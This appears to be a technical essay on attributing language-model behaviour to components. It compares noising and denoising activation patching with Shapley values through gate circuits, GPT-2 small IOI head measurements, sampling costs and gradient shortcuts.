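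Adding the midpoint of the curve improves the estimate. Simpson's rule, a standard formula for numerical integration, gives (D + 4g(1/2) + Z)/6, which is exact if at most four components interact at once. For the ten-way AND it gives 0.168, still well above the Shapley value of 0.1. Unlike D and Z, the midpoint requires averaging over many coalitions.

### A component that neither direction finds

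Intermediate coalitions have the greatest advantage in the circuit A AND (B OR C). This is the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit with a second head, where A is the "Peace" embedding and B and C are the heads that copy "Nobel". B and C have D = Z = 0, as before, while A has D = 0 and Z = 1.

Three components can join in six orders:

| Order | Component whose arrival raises the score to 1 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
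| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | A |
| C, A, B | A |
| C, B, A | A |

A's Shapley value is 4/6 = 2/3, and B and C get 1/6 each. Integrating A's curve, 2t − t², and the curve that B and C share, t − t², from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the same values.

The values are the same in a network with thousands of other components that don't matter. Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026), in *Verified SHAP*, prove a formula for the total Shapley weight of all coalitions that include r particular components and exclude s − r others:

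weight = 1 / [(s + 1) × (number of ways to choose r items from s)]

B matters only when A is in the coalition and C is not, so s = 2 and r = 1. The weight is 1/(3 × 2) = 1/6, however many other components there are. The same formula gives 1/k for a k-way AND, where all k − 1 partners must be in the coalition, and for a k-way OR, where all k − 1 must be out of it.

This circuit also shows differences between rules that agree on simple gates. The table includes the equal-surplus rule, one of the less compute-intensive alternatives that Liu, Parilina and Zhao describe. It gives each component its D, then divides the rest of the score equally among the components.

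| Rule | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Two-direction mean | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf value | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 5/4 |
| Equal surplus | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1 |

The noising effects happen to add up to the total here, but they give B and C nothing. Equal surplus also reaches the right total, but it gives A no more than B, although A is indispensable and B is not. Another rule that Liu, Parilina and Zhao describe combines v({i}) and v(N without i), with weights chosen to make the total right. On this circuit it gives B and C one half each and A nothing. Rules that use only the two ends can therefore easily reach the correct total, but the shares may not be sensible.

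The dual circuit is A OR (B AND C), in which A is the primary component and B and C together form its backup. A now has D = 1 and Z = 0, while B and C again have zero effect in both directions. The Shapley values are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

A Shapley value can also hide effects that patching reveals. Suppose A and B each score 1 alone but interfere with each other and score 0 together. Each has D = +1 and Z = −1, so both Shapley values are 0, and anyone who saw only these averages would conclude that neither component matters.

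### A toy network

Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, compare the two ends with the Shapley value in a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, a and b, and its output is

d = a + b − ab

Each of the two inputs reaches the output directly and through a neuron, c, that computes their product. These four paths are the players, and each has its own copy of its input. Corrupting a path sets its copy to zero. "Keep one" (denoising) leaves one path clean and corrupts the rest, while "remove one" (noising) corrupts only one path.

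| Path | Keep one (D) | Remove one (Z) | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a → d | a | a | a |
| a → c → d | 0 | −ab | −ab/2 |
| b → c → d | 0 | −ab | −ab/2 |
| b → d | b | b | b |
| Sum | a + b | a + b − 2ab | a + b − ab |

Removing either path through c removes the whole product, so the noising effects count it twice. Keeping only one of these paths doesn't produce the product, so the denoising effects leave it out. Shapley values split the product between the two paths, and they are the only one of the three measures whose sum equals the output.

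If each input is 0 or 1, the network is an OR gate. At a = b = 1, the denoising effects add up to 2, the noising effects to 0 and the Shapley values to 1. The inputs are OR-like because the two paths through c act like an AND gate whose output is subtracted, since the product appears only when both are clean.

The example shows double counting, but it can't show an advantage of the Shapley value over the two-direction mean of D and Z. Its only interaction is between two paths, so both measures equal exactly −ab/2 for each path.

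Liu, Ganguli and colleagues get the Shapley column without running every coalition. They move the whole input gradually from its corrupted value to its clean one and add up each path's effect along the way. This reproduces Owen's integral when the output is linear in each path's copy of the input, because setting every copy to a fraction t then has the same expected effect as switching each one on with probability t. Softmax and normalization break this condition in transformers, so the two methods can give different results.

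### An AND-like and an OR-like head with the same mean

In the IOI measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, a name mover with a negative gap closely matches an S-inhibition head with a positive gap. The table shows that pair and two others, with effects measured in logit difference.

| Head | Group | D | Z | Gap | Two-direction mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.0 | Name mover | +0.821 | +0.378 | −0.443 | +0.60 |
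| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | +1.214 | +1.236 | +0.60 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 | +0.31 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | +0.127 | +0.505 | +0.378 | +0.32 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | +0.076 | −0.024 | −0.100 | +0.03 |
| 0.1 | Duplicate-token | −0.142 | +0.181 | +0.322 | +0.02 |

The two-direction means of heads 10.0 and 8.6 differ by only 0.003, well within the margin of error, even though restoring 10.0 in the corrupted run recovers a substantial part of the logit difference and restoring 8.6 recovers none. In a two-player game between a head and its bypass, the two-direction mean is the exact Shapley value, so these heads have practically the same Shapley value in their own games. Their values could still differ in a game with all the heads as players, because the ends of the curve don't determine the area under it.

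The averages for heads 9.6 and 7.3 also nearly match, although only patching 9.6 does harm in the clean run. Head 0.1's average is close to zero because its noising and denoising effects have opposite signs.

The mean identifies important heads better than either direction alone. The eight highest means among all 144 heads belong to the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads and induction head 5.5. Ranking by D alone puts 8.6 near the bottom, and ranking by Z alone puts 9.6 there. The mean ranks both groups highly but does not distinguish between them.

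### What a correct total is good for

When shares add up to the total, a researcher can say that a group of heads accounts for 40% of a behaviour without counting any of it twice. Individual patching effects don't add up this way. For the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, the denoising effects sum to 3.51 and the noising effects to 5.66, while corrupting all 26 together lowers the logit difference by 4.75. In the noising game with these heads as players, their Shapley values would sum to exactly 4.75. Averaging each head's noising and denoising effects gives a total of 4.59, which is close to 4.75, but the two totals need not match.

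Removing a group with a 40% share won't necessarily remove 40% of the behaviour. In a two-way OR, each component has a share of one half, but removing either one alone does no damage, while removing both destroys the score. Liu, Parilina and Zhao ran a similar test on input features by deleting the highest-ranked ones and retraining the model. The exact Shapley ranking identified the most damaging deletions in only one of the four settings where they could compute it.

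### Credit for redundant parts

Critics object that the Shapley value gives credit to redundant parts. In *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems*, Lei You (2026) proves that an AI model can have a positive Shapley value even if its responses are a fixed weighted average of those of the other models in a collection. An operator could drop that model and send its queries to the others at random, in proportion to the weights, without changing the expected response.

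*MinShap* (2026) gives an example with three input features in a chain. The second feature is the first plus random noise, the third is the second plus noise, and the outcome is the third plus noise. Used alone, the features explain 1, 2 and 3 units of the outcome's variance, respectively. The first two add nothing once the third is known, so both have Z = 0. Their Shapley values are still 1/3 and 5/6, and the third feature's is 11/6. A researcher who wanted the smallest sufficient set of features would keep only the third.

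You's answer is that the Shapley value is a method for sharing credit, and that finding parts to remove is a different task. The OR gate supports this answer. Both of its inputs have Z = 0, which correctly shows that either one can be removed alone, but a researcher who removed both would destroy the behaviour. Their Shapley shares of one half each show that the pair matters, but not that one input would be enough, because the inputs of a two-way AND have the same shares.

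Another answer is to give up equal treatment. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) discusses a proposal under which a fully redundant feature gets no credit if it is a causal descendant of other features in the model. This requires a causal order, as do the asymmetric Shapley values used for the copying chain. Two backup heads in the same layer have no such order, so giving one all the credit would be arbitrary.

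### How finely to divide the network

Shapley values also depend on which parts count as separate players. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) studies payments to people who supply training data. Suppose suppliers A and B are both necessary, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If A splits its data between two accounts and all three datasets are necessary, each dataset gets 1/3. A's total rises to 2/3 and B's share falls to 1/3, although the combined data is the same.

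A researcher can cause the same change unintentionally by dividing the network more finely. Suppose an attention head and an MLP layer form an AND gate. The head's Shapley value is 1/2 if the layer is one player, but 1/11 if the layer is split into neurons and ten of them are necessary. The head's noising effect stays at 1 and its denoising effect at 0, because neither depends on how the rest of the network is divided.

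Splitting a part can also lower its total. *False-Name Manipulations in Weighted Voting Games* (2014) studies games in which a coalition wins if its combined weight reaches a quota. Let A and B have a weight of 2 each, and split B into two parts with a weight of 1 each:

| Quota | Circuit before the split | Circuit after the split | A's share | Total share of B's parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A AND B | A AND B₁ AND B₂ | 1/2 → 1/3 | 1/2 → 2/3 |
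| 3 | A AND B | A AND (B₁ OR B₂) | 1/2 → 2/3 | 1/2 → 1/3 |

B's total rises if both parts are necessary and falls if either is enough. In games of this kind with n players, splitting one player in two can at most double its total or divide it by (n + 1)/2. The fall from 1/2 to 1/3 is therefore the largest possible with two players.

Burnat and Davidson prove that no payment rule can both match the Shapley value exactly and rule out gains from splitting. The conflict extends beyond the Shapley value, because any rule that treats interchangeable players equally and shares out the full total must give B 1/2 in a two-way AND but 1/3 when A splits in two and the AND becomes three-way. B's share also changes under the Banzhaf value, where the split leaves A's total at 1/2 but lowers B's value from 1/2 to 1/4.

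The usual remedy is to decide which parts belong together before calculating the shares. Burnat and Davidson group near-identical data into clusters and make each cluster one player. In their tests on synthetic data, suppliers who submitted copies under several names received 1.74 times their honest payment under the ordinary Shapley value, and 0.96 times with clusters. The Owen value, which is distinct from Owen's integral, keeps the parts as players but first divides the total among groups. With A's halves in one group, each half gets 1/4 and B keeps 1/2.

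Both remedies need a way to find the groups. Similarity can reveal copies, such as two heads that write the same name, but it may not reveal two halves of one mechanism, because the halves can do quite different things. Burnat and Davidson face the same difficulty when a supplier divides a dataset into parts that don't overlap, since comparing the examples doesn't reveal that the parts belong together.

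Once the players are fixed, a group's total Shapley value can stay the same even when credit moves between its members. Basteck and Huettner (2023), in *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value*, give the example of a company that advertises by search, display and email. If the company credits email alone with some of the sales that search and email make together, the combined Shapley value of search and email doesn't change, as long as their interactions with display stay the same. This is because the reassignment changes only dividends that go entirely to search and email, and the sum of those dividends stays the same.

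For a network, this means that the total for a group of heads doesn't depend on how its members divide their joint contribution. This guarantee doesn't hold if the reassignment also changes how email works with display. In Basteck and Huettner's example, such a change raises the combined value of search and email by 2.

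## What do measurements of intermediate coalitions show, and what do they cost?

In a language model, a component's Shapley value depends mostly on coalitions that neither denoising nor noising measures. With only a handful of components, a researcher can measure every coalition. Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues did this in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* for all 2^10 = 1,024 coalitions of ten heads from the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small.

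### Ten heads in every combination

The ten heads are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, induction head 5.5, duplicate-token head 3.0 and previous-token head 4.11. The input is always the clean prompt. Heads in the coalition run normally, and heads outside it output their average activation over 30 sentences with three unrelated names. This is a noising game, except that averages replace the activations from a single corrupted prompt. The coalition value is the logit difference averaged over 30 prompts. Aghilar and colleagues repeated all the runs with five samples of prompts, which took about 21 minutes in total on one CPU.

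Each head has 512 marginal contributions, one for every coalition of the other nine. Three of them summarise the head:

smallest contribution of i = minimum over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

largest contribution of i = maximum over S of [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

lone contribution of i = v({i}) − v(∅)

Aghilar and colleagues call the smallest contribution "uniqueness", the rise from the smallest to the lone contribution "redundancy", and the rise from the lone to the largest contribution "synergy". For both AND and OR gates, the smallest contribution is 0 and the largest is 1. The lone contribution is 0 for AND, so the whole range is synergy, and 1 for OR, so the whole range is redundancy.

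The results, in units of logit difference, are:

| Head | Group | Smallest | Lone | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | −0.271 | −0.052 | +0.534 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | −1.214 | +0.153 | +0.191 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.245 | −0.235 | +0.783 |
| 7.3 | S-inhibition | +0.135 | +0.222 | +0.652 |
| 7.9 | S-inhibition | +0.366 | +0.457 | +1.130 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | +0.320 | +0.467 | +1.815 |
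| 8.10 | S-inhibition | +0.274 | +0.422 | +1.270 |
| 5.5 | Induction | +0.222 | +0.369 | +1.508 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | +0.156 | +0.320 | +1.116 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | −0.041 | −0.020 | +0.441 |

The S-inhibition, induction and duplicate-token heads help in all 512 contexts, though by very different amounts. The three name movers and head 4.11 help in some contexts and hurt in others.

For nine of the ten heads, the lone contribution is in the bottom 27% of the range, so these heads do much less alone than with the right partners. The clearest case is head 10.0, which lowers the logit difference by 0.235 on its own, almost its worst result, but raises it by 0.783 in its best context. Head 9.9 has a similar but milder pattern.

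Head 9.6 has the opposite pattern. Its contribution alone is close to its largest, and in its worst context it lowers the logit difference by 1.214. Aghilar and colleagues attribute this to a known role as a "backup/anti-name-mover", but Wang and colleagues classified 9.6 as an ordinary name mover. Another possible explanation is overcorrection by other heads, which could also explain the head's negative noising effect.

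The 1,024 coalition values determine every head's Shapley value exactly, while the three summary numbers only bound it. The lone contribution has a weight of one tenth, and the remaining weight falls on contributions between the smallest and the largest. The Shapley value of head 8.6 must therefore be between 0.33 and 1.68, so it is positive. For head 10.0 the range is −0.24 to 0.68, so the bounds don't determine the sign.

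Aghilar and colleagues also measured how pairs of heads interact in each context:

v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S)

For each pair, they recorded the strongest positive interaction (synergy) and the strongest negative interaction (redundancy) over all contexts. Pairs of induction head 5.5 and an S-inhibition head average 0.383 for synergy and 0.003 for redundancy. This agrees with the AND-like relationship that Vaidvanathan and colleagues found between S-inhibition heads and the heads that supply them. Heads 5.5 and 3.0 have no synergy and a redundancy of 0.226, as expected of two heads that signal the same repetition.

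The name movers are harder to classify. Their pairs average 0.272 for synergy and 0.165 for redundancy, so they can be synergistic or redundant depending on which other heads are present. The paper's appendix describes pairs within the name-mover and S-inhibition groups as mainly redundant, but its figures are higher for synergy than for redundancy in both groups (0.200 against 0.039 for S-inhibition).

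### Head 9.9 alone in two experiments

Aghilar and colleagues call a head's lone contribution its "activation-patching" score. It compares a run in which all ten heads output averages with a run in which nine do, so it measures the empty end of the game. Mean ablation usually means removing one head from an intact model, which would measure the full end. They conclude that patching nearly misses heads 9.9, 10.0 and 4.11, but this applies only to keeping one head, not to removing one. They also report a perfect rank correlation between the lone contribution and the patching score, but these are the same quantity by definition.

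Keeping only one head can give a very different result from denoising it. The lone contribution of 9.9 is −0.052, whereas its denoising effect in the measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues is +2.575. The main reason is probably that the head receives different inputs. In the ten-head game, 9.9 runs live while all four S-inhibition heads output averages, so they can't steer it away from "John". In the denoising run, 9.9's output is cached from a clean run in which those heads steered it to "Mary".

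The same comparison is possible for seven of the ten heads:

| Head | Range in the ten-head game | D | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | −0.271 to +0.534 | +2.575 | +0.294 |
| 9.6 | −1.214 to +0.191 | +1.085 | −0.473 |
| 10.0 | −0.245 to +0.783 | +0.821 | +0.378 |
| 7.3 | +0.135 to +0.652 | +0.127 | +0.505 |
| 8.6 | +0.320 to +1.815 | −0.021 | +1.214 |
| 5.5 | +0.222 to +1.508 | +0.020 | +1.082 |
| 3.0 | +0.156 to +1.116 | 0.000 | +0.544 |

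For all seven heads, the noising effect is within the range of the head's 512 contributions and the denoising effect is outside it, although heads 10.0 and 7.3 are outside by less than 0.04. The name movers' denoising effects are above the range, which the cached work of earlier heads would explain. The other four heads' denoising effects are below it, perhaps because the corrupted prompt doesn't mention "Mary".

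This is an illustration rather than a controlled test, because the two experiments differ in more than whether the heads are live or cached. One uses average activations and the other uses a paired prompt. The rest of the model also reads the clean prompt in one experiment and the corrupted prompt in the other.

A head's contribution also depends on which heads are players. Aghilar and colleagues extended the game to 26 heads, 23 of which belong to the published circuit. The contribution of head 9.9 alone fell from −0.052 to −0.525, and that of 8.6 alone fell from 0.467 to 0.017. These numbers could not have changed if both games had ablated every head outside the coalition, so the heads outside the game must have stayed intact. In the ten-head game, 8.6 could still act through the backup name movers. The larger game includes five of the eight backups, so those five are ablated when 8.6 is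 alone.

The negative name movers make the two largest lone contributions in the 26-head game, +1.052 for head 10.7 and +1.169 for head 11.10, although both have negative denoising and noising effects. A plausible explanation is that the model favors the wrong name when the rest of the circuit is missing, so a head that suppresses whichever name the model favors then helps.

### Sparse features, attention channels and lesions

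In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested how well the individual effects of features predict their joint effects. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features of a sparse autoencoder at one layer and token position. They removed random subsets of these features, left the rest of the activation unchanged, and measured the model's output. They sampled 384 of the 65,536 possible subsets, used 256 to fit a prediction, and tested it on the other 128. They did this for three models on six tasks, including IOI and Greater-Than, for a total of 18 settings.

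Adding up individual effects predicted the output well, leaving a median of 1.5% to 8.2% of the variation unexplained, depending on the setting. Including a term for each pair of features improved the predicted ranking of subsets in all 18 settings and raised the average rank correlation from 0.978 to 0.996.

These features form a single game, because none of them feeds into another and the rest of the activation stays fixed. If they interact only in pairs, the two-direction mean is each feature's exact Shapley value. But the experiment mostly sampled subsets of about eight features. For any one feature, the coalitions with at most one of the other 15 present, or at most one absent, carry a quarter of the Shapley weight but made up 0.1% of the sampling distribution. The best additive fit under uniform sampling gives Banzhaf values. Ma and colleagues discuss the weighting that would give Shapley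 values instead, and conclude that the two values suit different questions.

Halving the amount removed made the outputs closer to additive in eight of nine settings. This fits the curvature formula, in which interactions shrink faster than the effects themselves. Additivity also depends on the choice of players. When Ma and colleagues rotated the 16 features into random mixtures that spanned the same directions, the unexplained variation in one Mistral setting rose from 2.2% to 12%.

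The additive prediction was much less accurate for steering, which means adding directions to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Ma and colleagues added combinations of 16 directions, each at a different layer of Llama 3.1 8B, and measured accuracy on 1,400 exam questions. Individual effects left 64% of the variation unexplained, and adding pairwise terms reduced this only to 39%. Directions added at earlier layers can influence later layers here, which may create more interactions, but the measured outcome is also different, so the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

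Saurez and colleagues computed exact Shapley values in their query, key and value game for heads in the IOI task. The query has the largest share in name movers, which fits the circuit because the S-inhibition heads steer where the name movers attend. In the S-inhibition heads, the key has the largest share. But the game ends at the head's output, so it excludes any later response that strengthens or cancels it.

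*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) also estimated Shapley values by removing units, in this case filters in a larger network, the image classifier Inception-v3. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values destroyed the network's accuracy.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, applied the idea to a wider range of models under the name multi-perturbation Shapley analysis, including Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with 256 expert subnetworks, eight in each of 32 layers. They estimated each expert's contribution to arithmetic, identifying languages and recalling capital cities. They then ranked the experts by their contribution to arithmetic and removed them while the model solved school mathematics problems. Accuracy started at about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced it by only 14%, while removing the 40 highest-ranked ones reduced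 it to zero.

Removing the lowest-ranked expert slightly improved accuracy, but removing the lowest five reduced it by 4% on average. Dixit and colleagues trained two smaller networks to classify handwritten digits, one with a penalty on large weights and one without. Removing the 40 highest-ranked of 200 neurons left accuracy at chance level in the network trained with the penalty, but at 50% in the other. They conclude that the network trained without the penalty spread its computation more evenly.

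These removal tests show that Shapley rankings find important units. They are weaker evidence that measuring intermediate coalitions is worth the extra computation, because ranking units by single removals might find many of the same ones.

### Sampling orders instead of running every coalition

All 144 heads of GPT-2 small have about 2 × 10^43 coalitions, so a researcher has to estimate their Shapley values from a sample. The standard method, permutation sampling, follows from the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

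1. Choose one of the two games, and put the 144 heads in a random order.
2. Start with the empty coalition and record the score.
3. Add the heads one at a time in that order and run the model after each addition. The change in score is the new head's marginal contribution.
4. Repeat with new random orders, and average each head's contributions.

The contributions within an order always add up to v(N) − v(∅), so the estimated shares have the right total even after one order, but the individual shares can still be inaccurate when few orders are sampled.

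Each order passes through 145 coalitions, from empty to full. The empty and full coalitions are the same in every order, so each order needs 143 new forward passes. Estimating Shapley values from 400 orders therefore takes about 57,200 forward passes per prompt pair, nearly 200 times the 290 needed to measure D and Z for all the heads.

If marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, their standard deviation is at most 1, and the standard error after 400 orders is at most 1/√400 = 0.05. That isn't very precise, because 144 heads sharing a total of 1 have an average share of only 0.007. Guaranteeing a standard error of at most 0.005 would take 40,000 orders, or about 5.7 million runs.

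The real error may be much smaller, because a standard deviation is at most half the range. In the ten-head game, the contributions of head 8.6 span 1.5 units of logit difference. If the range were the same with 144 players, 400 orders would give a standard error of at most 0.04 units, or about 1% of the clean logit difference.

There are several ways to lower the cost:

- **Run all the coalitions of a small game.** With up to 12 players, this takes fewer runs than 400 orders. The ten-head game needs 1,024 runs, while 400 orders would take about 3,600.
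- **Use a new order for each prompt pair.** To estimate average Shapley values over a dataset, a researcher can run one order on each of 400 pairs instead of 400 orders on every pair. The bound of 0.05 still holds, and the total stays below 60,000 runs.
- **Focus on the most important components.** Ghorbani and Zou used a bandit algorithm, which adapts its sampling as results arrive. It found the neurons with the largest Shapley values orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods.
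- **Pair each order with its reverse.** A head that joins before a given partner in one order joins after it in the other. Averaging the two gives the head exactly half of every pairwise dividend.

If no more than two heads interact at a time, one ordering of the heads and its reverse are enough to compute every head's Shapley value exactly, which takes about 290 runs. The two-direction mean is also exact in that case and takes the same number of runs. The remaining 57,000 or so runs are useful only to the extent that interactions among three or more heads matter.

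Comparing neighbouring coalitions, as permutation sampling always does, can also reduce variance. When Aghilar and colleagues estimated pairwise interactions, they evaluated all four coalitions in the same context instead of drawing a new context for each. For the same number of evaluations, this lowered the variance by a median factor of 886 across the 45 pairs of heads. In a test on a three-input XOR, however, it increased the variance slightly.

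### Gradient shortcuts

Attribution patching estimates patching effects without running the patches. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the score, which measures how quickly the score changes as the activation changes. Write h for the component's clean activation and h' for its corrupted one:

D(i) ≈ (h − h') · gradient in the corrupted run

Z(i) ≈ (h − h') · gradient in the clean run

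One backward pass gives the gradients for every component, so both directions for all 144 heads take two forward and two backward passes instead of 290 forward passes.

Attribution patching estimates can be wrong when the score isn't linear in the activation. Suppose the score is 1 − (1 − x)², where x is the only component and goes from 0 to 1. D and Z are both 1, because x has nothing to interact with. But the gradient is 2 at x = 0 and 0 at x = 1, so attribution patching estimates D = 2 and Z = 0, a large OR-like gap where the true gap is zero. The true gap depends only on curvature between a component and its bypass, while the estimated gap also includes curvature in the component's own effect. Saurez and colleagues mention this kind of saturation and sensitivity to normalization as weaknesses of gradient-based methods.

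Integrated gradients, which Liu, Ganguli and colleagues used for the paths of their toy network, avoid relying on a single point by adding up small steps from corrupted to clean. For a score f with corrupted inputs x' and clean inputs x, the contribution of input i is

(x_i − x'_i) × ∫ ∂f/∂x_i at (x' + α(x − x')) dα, from α = 0 to α = 1

In the example, the gradient averages 1 along the way, which is the correct effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) identifies the formula with the Aumann–Shapley value, a version of the Shapley value for quantities that can vary continuously. α makes every input partly clean at once, whereas t in Owen's integral is the probability that an input is clean.

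*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) proves that the Shapley value and integrated gradients agree exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear part and a separable part. The multilinear part is linear in each input while the others are fixed, and each term of the separable part depends on only one input. For example, xy and x² satisfy the condition, but x²y does not. If x and y both go from 0 to 1, the Shapley value divides x²y equally, because neither input has any effect alone, while integrated gradients give 2/3 to x and 1/3 to y.

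Components in series cause another difference. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues define a component's contribution as the sum over the paths through it. In the copying chain, the only path runs through both A and B, so each has a contribution of 1, twice its Shapley value. The contributions add up to the change in output only if every path passes through exactly one of the components, as with the 12 heads of one layer and the residual stream that bypasses them.

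Liu, Ganguli and colleagues compared their contributions with direct patching in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took 100 strong paths through one neuron and measured each path's effect in 3,001 contexts, averaged over images of the digit 3. In 3,000 of these contexts, they set each of the other 127 neurons in the layer to its value on a black image with probability 0.1, 0.25 or 0.5. In the remaining context, they left all 127 unchanged, which gives the effect of removing one path from the intact network.

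The gradient-based contributions stayed close to the patching effects, with differences much smaller than many of the changes between contexts. However, at least half of the other neurons were clean on average in every context. The experiment covers Owen's curve only at t = 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 1, so it doesn't test the end where one path is kept or the full Shapley average.

Integrated gradients requires a modest amount of compute. In another experiment, on a model of the mouse retina, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues used 32 steps and reproduced the total change in output with a median error of 0.016%. With 32 steps, computing the contributions of all the heads in GPT-2 small would take 32 forward and 32 backward passes, although a transformer might need more steps for the same accuracy.

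### States that no prompt produces

Every coalition except the empty and full ones mixes clean and corrupted components in a way that may never occur on ordinary text. Denoising and noising also mix them, but they change only one component. The Shapley average over 144 heads gives every coalition size the same weight, so on average about 36 heads differ from the majority.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that three common types of intervention push activations away from their natural values. One of them only shifts activations along a single average direction, but it can still change the model's behaviour in the intended way. Even simple interventions can therefore create unnatural activations, and a patch that produces the expected output may rely on them.

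Average activations raise the same concern, since Vaidvanathan and colleagues object that mean ablation inserts an activation no input produces. Their criticism applies to every coalition in the ten-head game except the full one. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues argue that patching can push a network outside its operating range, and prefer the small steps of integrated gradients. But those steps can also pass through points that don't correspond to any word, such as the one halfway between the embeddings of "Mary" and "Alice".

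Aghilar and colleagues define their target as the network's output under the intervention, so an unnatural state can't make the measurement wrong. This is a good answer if the aim is to predict what happens when someone removes or edits parts of a model, because those changes also create mixed states. It is less convincing for explaining how the model handles an ordinary sentence.

Some mixed states correspond to real prompts. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, a random word followed by "Peace" produces the state in which the "Peace" embedding is clean and the "Nobel" head is corrupted. The prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" allows a similar check for IOI, because it contains both names to copy but no repetition to detect. If corrupting only the repetition-detecting heads on the original prompt produces a similar output, we can probably learn something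 about normal behaviour from that coalition.

Other coalitions are harder to interpret. For example, when only the 26 circuit heads are corrupted, the other 118 push the model towards the wrong name. They may do this whenever the circuit fails, or they may be reacting to a combination of inputs they would never normally receive. The Shapley average includes such coalitions either way.

Giving less weight to the middle coalitions would reduce this problem, but for some circuits the shares would no longer add up to the total. A researcher who needs them to add up therefore has to accept the mixed states, or choose players and prompts for which those states are realistic.

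## What should be reported beside or instead of the average?

A researcher who has run both patching directions can report both D and Z without further patching runs. The two-direction mean and the direction gap together give the same information, since D is the mean minus half the gap and Z is the mean plus half the gap. The mean alone does not distinguish name mover 10.0 from S-inhibition head 8.6.

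### Four profiles

The table gives a first reading of each pair. "Large" refers to size, whatever the sign.

| Profile | What it suggests | What else could cause it | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|
| D and Z both large | The component contributes separately from the others | Components in series, as in the copying chain; interactions that cancel | Patch it together with the components before and after it, and check whether the effects add |
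| Only Z large | AND-like: it needs a partner | The corrupted prompt lacks information that later components need | Restore it together with the suspected partner, or corrupt less of the prompt |
| Only D large | OR-like: something else can replace it | Normalization, or weaker suppression by later heads | Corrupt the likely substitutes first, then the component; repeat with normalization frozen |
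| Both near zero | It may not matter for this contrast | The same activation in both runs; a hidden backup; a threshold; opposite effects on different prompts | Change the corruption, look at single prompts, and patch pairs from both ends |

A component can matter even when its noising and denoising effects are both near zero. Suppose the score is 1 when at least two of three components are clean, and 0 otherwise. Restoring one component in the corrupted run isn't enough to raise the score, and corrupting one in the clean run leaves the two that are needed. All three components therefore have D = 0 and Z = 0, although together they produce the whole score and each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The interchangeable heads B and C in A AND (B OR C) also have D = 0 and Z = 0, but there the reason is that restoring either one alone leaves A corrupted, and corrupting either one leaves the other to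 replace it.

A large Z often comes from a component that works only when other components are working too. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports such a head in a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions. The researchers added the heads of a six-head circuit one at a time. The fifth raised the classification score (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect) from 0.909 to 0.947, and they concluded that it works only when the earlier four are present. But this measures the head's marginal contribution to only one coalition. To show the dependence, they would also have to add the head without the other four.

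The third profile can arise from redundancy alone. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves that when several components each carry a signal strong enough to change a decision, patching any one of them changes it, but removing any one may not. The proof also covers a mismatch between the experiments, since the effect of patching depends on how much the signal differs between two inputs, while the effect of ablation depends on how strong it is on one input. If a signal is 5 on the clean prompt and 4 on the corrupted one, exchanging the activations changes it by 1, while deleting it on the clean prompt changes it by 5. A pair of effects is therefore easiest to interpret when both experiments exchange the same two activations.

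Both effects should also be reported with their signs and for the same component. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) studies a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Ablating head 2 has a large effect in layer 0, but patching head 2 has its largest effect in layer 13, where it moved the output away from the clean result by 18.5% of the gap. An unsigned score would make that look like recovery. Heads in different layers are separate components, so these two effects don't form a D and Z pair.

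### From pairs to gate labels

Chen and colleagues label edges, the connections from one component to another, by running a circuit-finding method once with noising and once with denoising. They label an edge AND if the method finds it only with noising, OR if it finds it only with denoising, and ADDER if it finds it with both.

They tried this with three methods on GPT-2 small. ACDC tests edges one at a time and permanently removes those that make little difference. EAP estimates the effect of every edge from gradients. EdgePruning learns a mask that determines which edges to keep.

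The labels on the IOI task were checked by removing one or two random edges into the same receiving component and measuring how much the model's output distribution changed, with 30 repeats per receiver. Removing two AND edges changed the output about as much as removing one. Removing one OR edge changed it little, and removing two ADDER edges changed it much more than removing one. This pattern is expected, but the OR result follows partly from the selection, because an edge gets the OR label when noising it alone has little effect. The comparison between one and two AND edges is a better test because the selection doesn't guarantee its result.

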